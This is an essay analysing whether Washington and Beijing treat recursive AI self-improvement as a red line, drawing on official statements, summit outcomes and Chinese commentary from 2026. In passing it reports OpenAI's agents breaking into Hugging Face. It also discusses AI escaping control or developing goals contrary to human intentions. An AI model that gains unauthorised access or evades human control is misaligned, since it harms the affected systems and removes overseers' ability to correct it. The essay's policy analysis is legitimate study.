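
### From human control to an "intelligence explosion"

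Xi has spoken more directly about losing control of AI. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency measures to keep AI under human control at all times. He took the same position around the September summit, according to *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* in The Straits Times.

"Human control" could mean a ban on fully automated research or ordinary regulation. Party commentary on the July speech mostly suggests regulation. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), published two days later, compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The risks it lists are biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data.

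The tone sharpened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong (2026) reported a growing view that loss of control is a real risk, and noted that an AI system can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a course its designers never imagined. But Zhong blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. Zhong also objected to countries putting their own security above that of others. A Chinese threat to sabotage American datacentres would be hard to reconcile with that objection.

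*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that *Qiushi* published a much starker warning in mid-November. The journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, some Chinese readers take the phrase 智能爆发 to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some may see the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

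The article is still the best public evidence that Chinese officials might come to see a recursion as dangerous. However, it covers only loss of control, which gives Beijing as much reason to supervise Chinese laboratories as to threaten American ones.

The phrase "red line" appears in Chinese official media, but with another meaning. Zhang (2026), the head of a provincial academy of social sciences, proposes using a list of prohibited practices to make safety red lines clear in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, published in the *People's Daily* on 1 December. The proposal concerns domestic regulation, and he does not mention self-improving AI.

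### What Chinese researchers say about self-improving AI

Chinese companies discuss recursive self-improvement as an engineering goal. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they might automate their research without expecting it to upset the balance between states.

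Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that China should not hold back AI development over such fears. The Russian site sia.ru reported his remarks in *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, via the *South China Morning Post* and the Russian agency TASS. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals. His concern is therefore loss of control rather than a foreign monopoly, since his rule would allow recursive self-improvement, however large the resulting lead, as long as each generation of AI kept the goals people had given it.

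Others doubt that AI can go that far. Wang Weiguang, a senior Party philosopher, argues that it will be difficult for AI ever to replace human thought completely, and that people who can create AI will surely be able to control it (in English in Cowhig, *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*, 2026). The scholar Jiang Yuhao points to AI's weak effect on productivity outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

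The people who hold these views are aware of the subject. As early as January 2026, the *People's Daily* ran a dialogue on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). Zeng Yi, who took part, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The obstacle to a Chinese red line is more practical, because Beijing could hardly threaten American companies over an activity that Chinese companies openly pursue unless it was also willing to stop its own companies.

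### Washington's refusal to slow down

Trump spent most of September 2026 dismissing the danger. He called growing concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection anyone needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported that he told the United Nations he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in. After the summit with Xi, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his claim that the country led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". The AI Futures Project estimated the lead at four to eight months.

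Disbelief only partly explains this position. Trump also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to the premise that a lead in AI could be decisive. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude from that premise that the state behind will try to stop the one ahead, but Trump, whose country is ahead, concluded that it should keep going. A government that expects its own companies to reach a recursion first has little reason to make recursion a red line, because the line would restrict those companies before anyone else's. American silence is therefore weak evidence against the prediction, and China's behavior is a better test of it.

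The Los Angeles Times reports that some of the most senior American officials also question whether anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, says that Chinese negotiators showed little interest in shared risks when that administration held talks. *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (Tech Times, 2026) also cites him as saying that American experts came to discuss safety while their Chinese counterparts wanted to discuss export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the United States could hold AI talks "because we are in the lead". If both men are right, each side mainly wants to discuss its position in the race.

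The most restrictive American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, has advised him on the bill. Its American director, Connor Leahy, calls recursive self-improvement "the most likely candidate for the point of no return". He wants the United States and China to monitor each other so that neither builds machines that improve themselves. His position is close to the recursion threshold, but he is an activist, and the bill conflicts with the president's stated policy.

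The American government may also lack the staff to judge the danger. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, writes that the policy plan Fist, Khan and colleagues published in the summer of 2026 includes measures to "improve state capacity to understand and respond to automated AI R&D". This recommendation suggests that the government does not yet have enough of that capacity.

Trump's tone softened in the autumn. At a rally on 14 October he said that AI could become "too 'super'" and that people had to keep an eye on it, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told reporters that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

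### Talks about accidents

Talks between the two governments have focused on accidents and weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin discussing AI safety, but progress was slow. A week before the September summit, one analyst thought it "entirely unlikely" that officials would meet before it. During the summit, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials from the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. The summit produced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a plan for further talks in November.

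A warning channel needs an agreed trigger, so the two states could have used the channel to define a threshold for automated research. Experts who spoke to VOA expected other triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson came closer to automated research by including unexpected behaviour during AI research.

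All three describe events in which something has gone wrong. Recursive self-improvement that ran smoothly would harm nobody at first and would trigger no call, although a rival that feared a monopoly would want to know about it more than about a hospital incident. Triolo also points out that each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on when to notify each other.

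The November meeting went a little further. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence but did not define it. Bessent said they agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how. Such a rule would not affect a recursion, because a laboratory could hand all its research to AI systems while generals still approved every strike.

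Since September the American government has called all AI "super intelligence", and Beijing has said that it "respects" this wording. An executive order of 29 September gave regulators 60 days to define the term in law. Until both governments agree on a narrower meaning, a warning not to build superintelligence could refer to anything from a chatbot to a system that can dictate terms to nuclear powers.

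### No declared red line

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly named automated AI research as a red line or threatened action over it. Officials have talked about human control, loss of control, incidents, military decisions and winning. Governments may have given private warnings, but none has become public.

Washington and Beijing had an obvious occasion to respond in September, when OpenAI announced its automated research intern and Anthropic reported that Claude led about a quarter of its research. If Beijing already regarded this trend as a threat to its survival, it would probably have at least asked how far the companies intended to go. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson did respond to the American debate over AI safety that month, but accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Washington's main response was a voluntary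 agreement with the largest technology companies on internal monitoring, outside audits and board committees, none of which limits how much research a company may automate.

OpenAI went further than either government. On 1 December Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Developers would first have to prove that people can still monitor the systems. HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線*, which describes the proposal, also links to an article whose headline says GPT-6.2 had reached a self-improvement threshold. If the headline refers to the threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, the model could still have been far from fully automating AI research.

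Both governments have taken steps that affect the other's AI, but for more familiar reasons than fear of automated research. In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the sale by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, but the following year's progress contradicted this. By November 2026 Washington had tightened its restrictions again, and Trump said he wanted China to have only "older chips". A government that feared recursive self-improvement in China would be unlikely to have approved the H200 sales, and ordinary rivalry is enough to explain the later restrictions.

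American officials have found evidence that entities linked to China are trying to steal or copy the best American models. Espionage is the lowest rung of the MAIM ladder, but these entities apparently want to catch up with American AI rather than stop it. Delaney lists this as a reason China might never resort to sabotage, since it need not fear a decisive American lead if it expects to follow closely behind.

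### Reading the silence

The two governments may not believe that a recursion would threaten them. Trump's "hoax" remark and Gao's insistence on development both suggest this. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that even if the Party feared an uncontrollable AI, it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that the Party wanted a negotiated solution. The *Qiushi* warning and Trump's later remarks are some evidence that the governments do see a threat, and Kyle Chan thinks that Chinese concern about loss of control is growing.

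The two governments may instead believe in the danger but think it has not arrived. People still directed research at the leading companies in 2026, so even a government that fully accepted *Superintelligence Strategy* had no fully automated research to attack. This is the most charitable explanation for the prediction, and it is partly right. But a government that stays silent until a rival has fully automated its research is too late to deter it and can only try to make the rival stop.

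Finally, the two governments may be sabotaging AI projects in secret, so the lack of news reports proves little. Secret sabotage would fit the prediction that states will try to stop dangerous projects, but it would fit the idea of a stable deterrent much less well, because an attack that nobody recognises cannot serve as a warning.

Analysts can't tell which of these explanations is right from silence alone. Suppose an analyst considers only these three and initially thinks them equally likely. The analyst puts the probability of silence up to December 2026 at 95 per cent if governments are disbelieving, 80 per cent if they are waiting and 90 per cent if they are acting secretly. After observing silence, the analyst should revise the probabilities of the three explanations to 36, 30 and 34 per cent, which is almost no change.

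Silence after a laboratory announced full automation would be much more informative than silence before it. If the probability of silence were then 90 per cent under disbelief, 10 per cent under waiting and 60 per cent under secret action, the probabilities of those three explanations would become 58, 5 and 37 per cent. Other evidence could also help distinguish between them.

| Evidence | If governments do not believe in the danger | If they are waiting | If they are acting secretly |
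|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked or declassified threat assessments | Automated research is missing or dismissed | They name a point at which to act | They treat it as a present threat |
| Questions in private talks | Accidents, chips and trade | Who directs research at the laboratories | Perhaps none, to avoid suspicion |
| Investigations of break-ins at laboratories | Theft of models | Spying on records of who makes research decisions | Malicious code in training systems |
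| First credible report of full automation | No official reaction | A warning or a demand for inspection | Unexplained failures at datacentres |

The first three kinds of evidence might stay secret for decades. The last could come by 2028, if the leading companies' forecasts are right.
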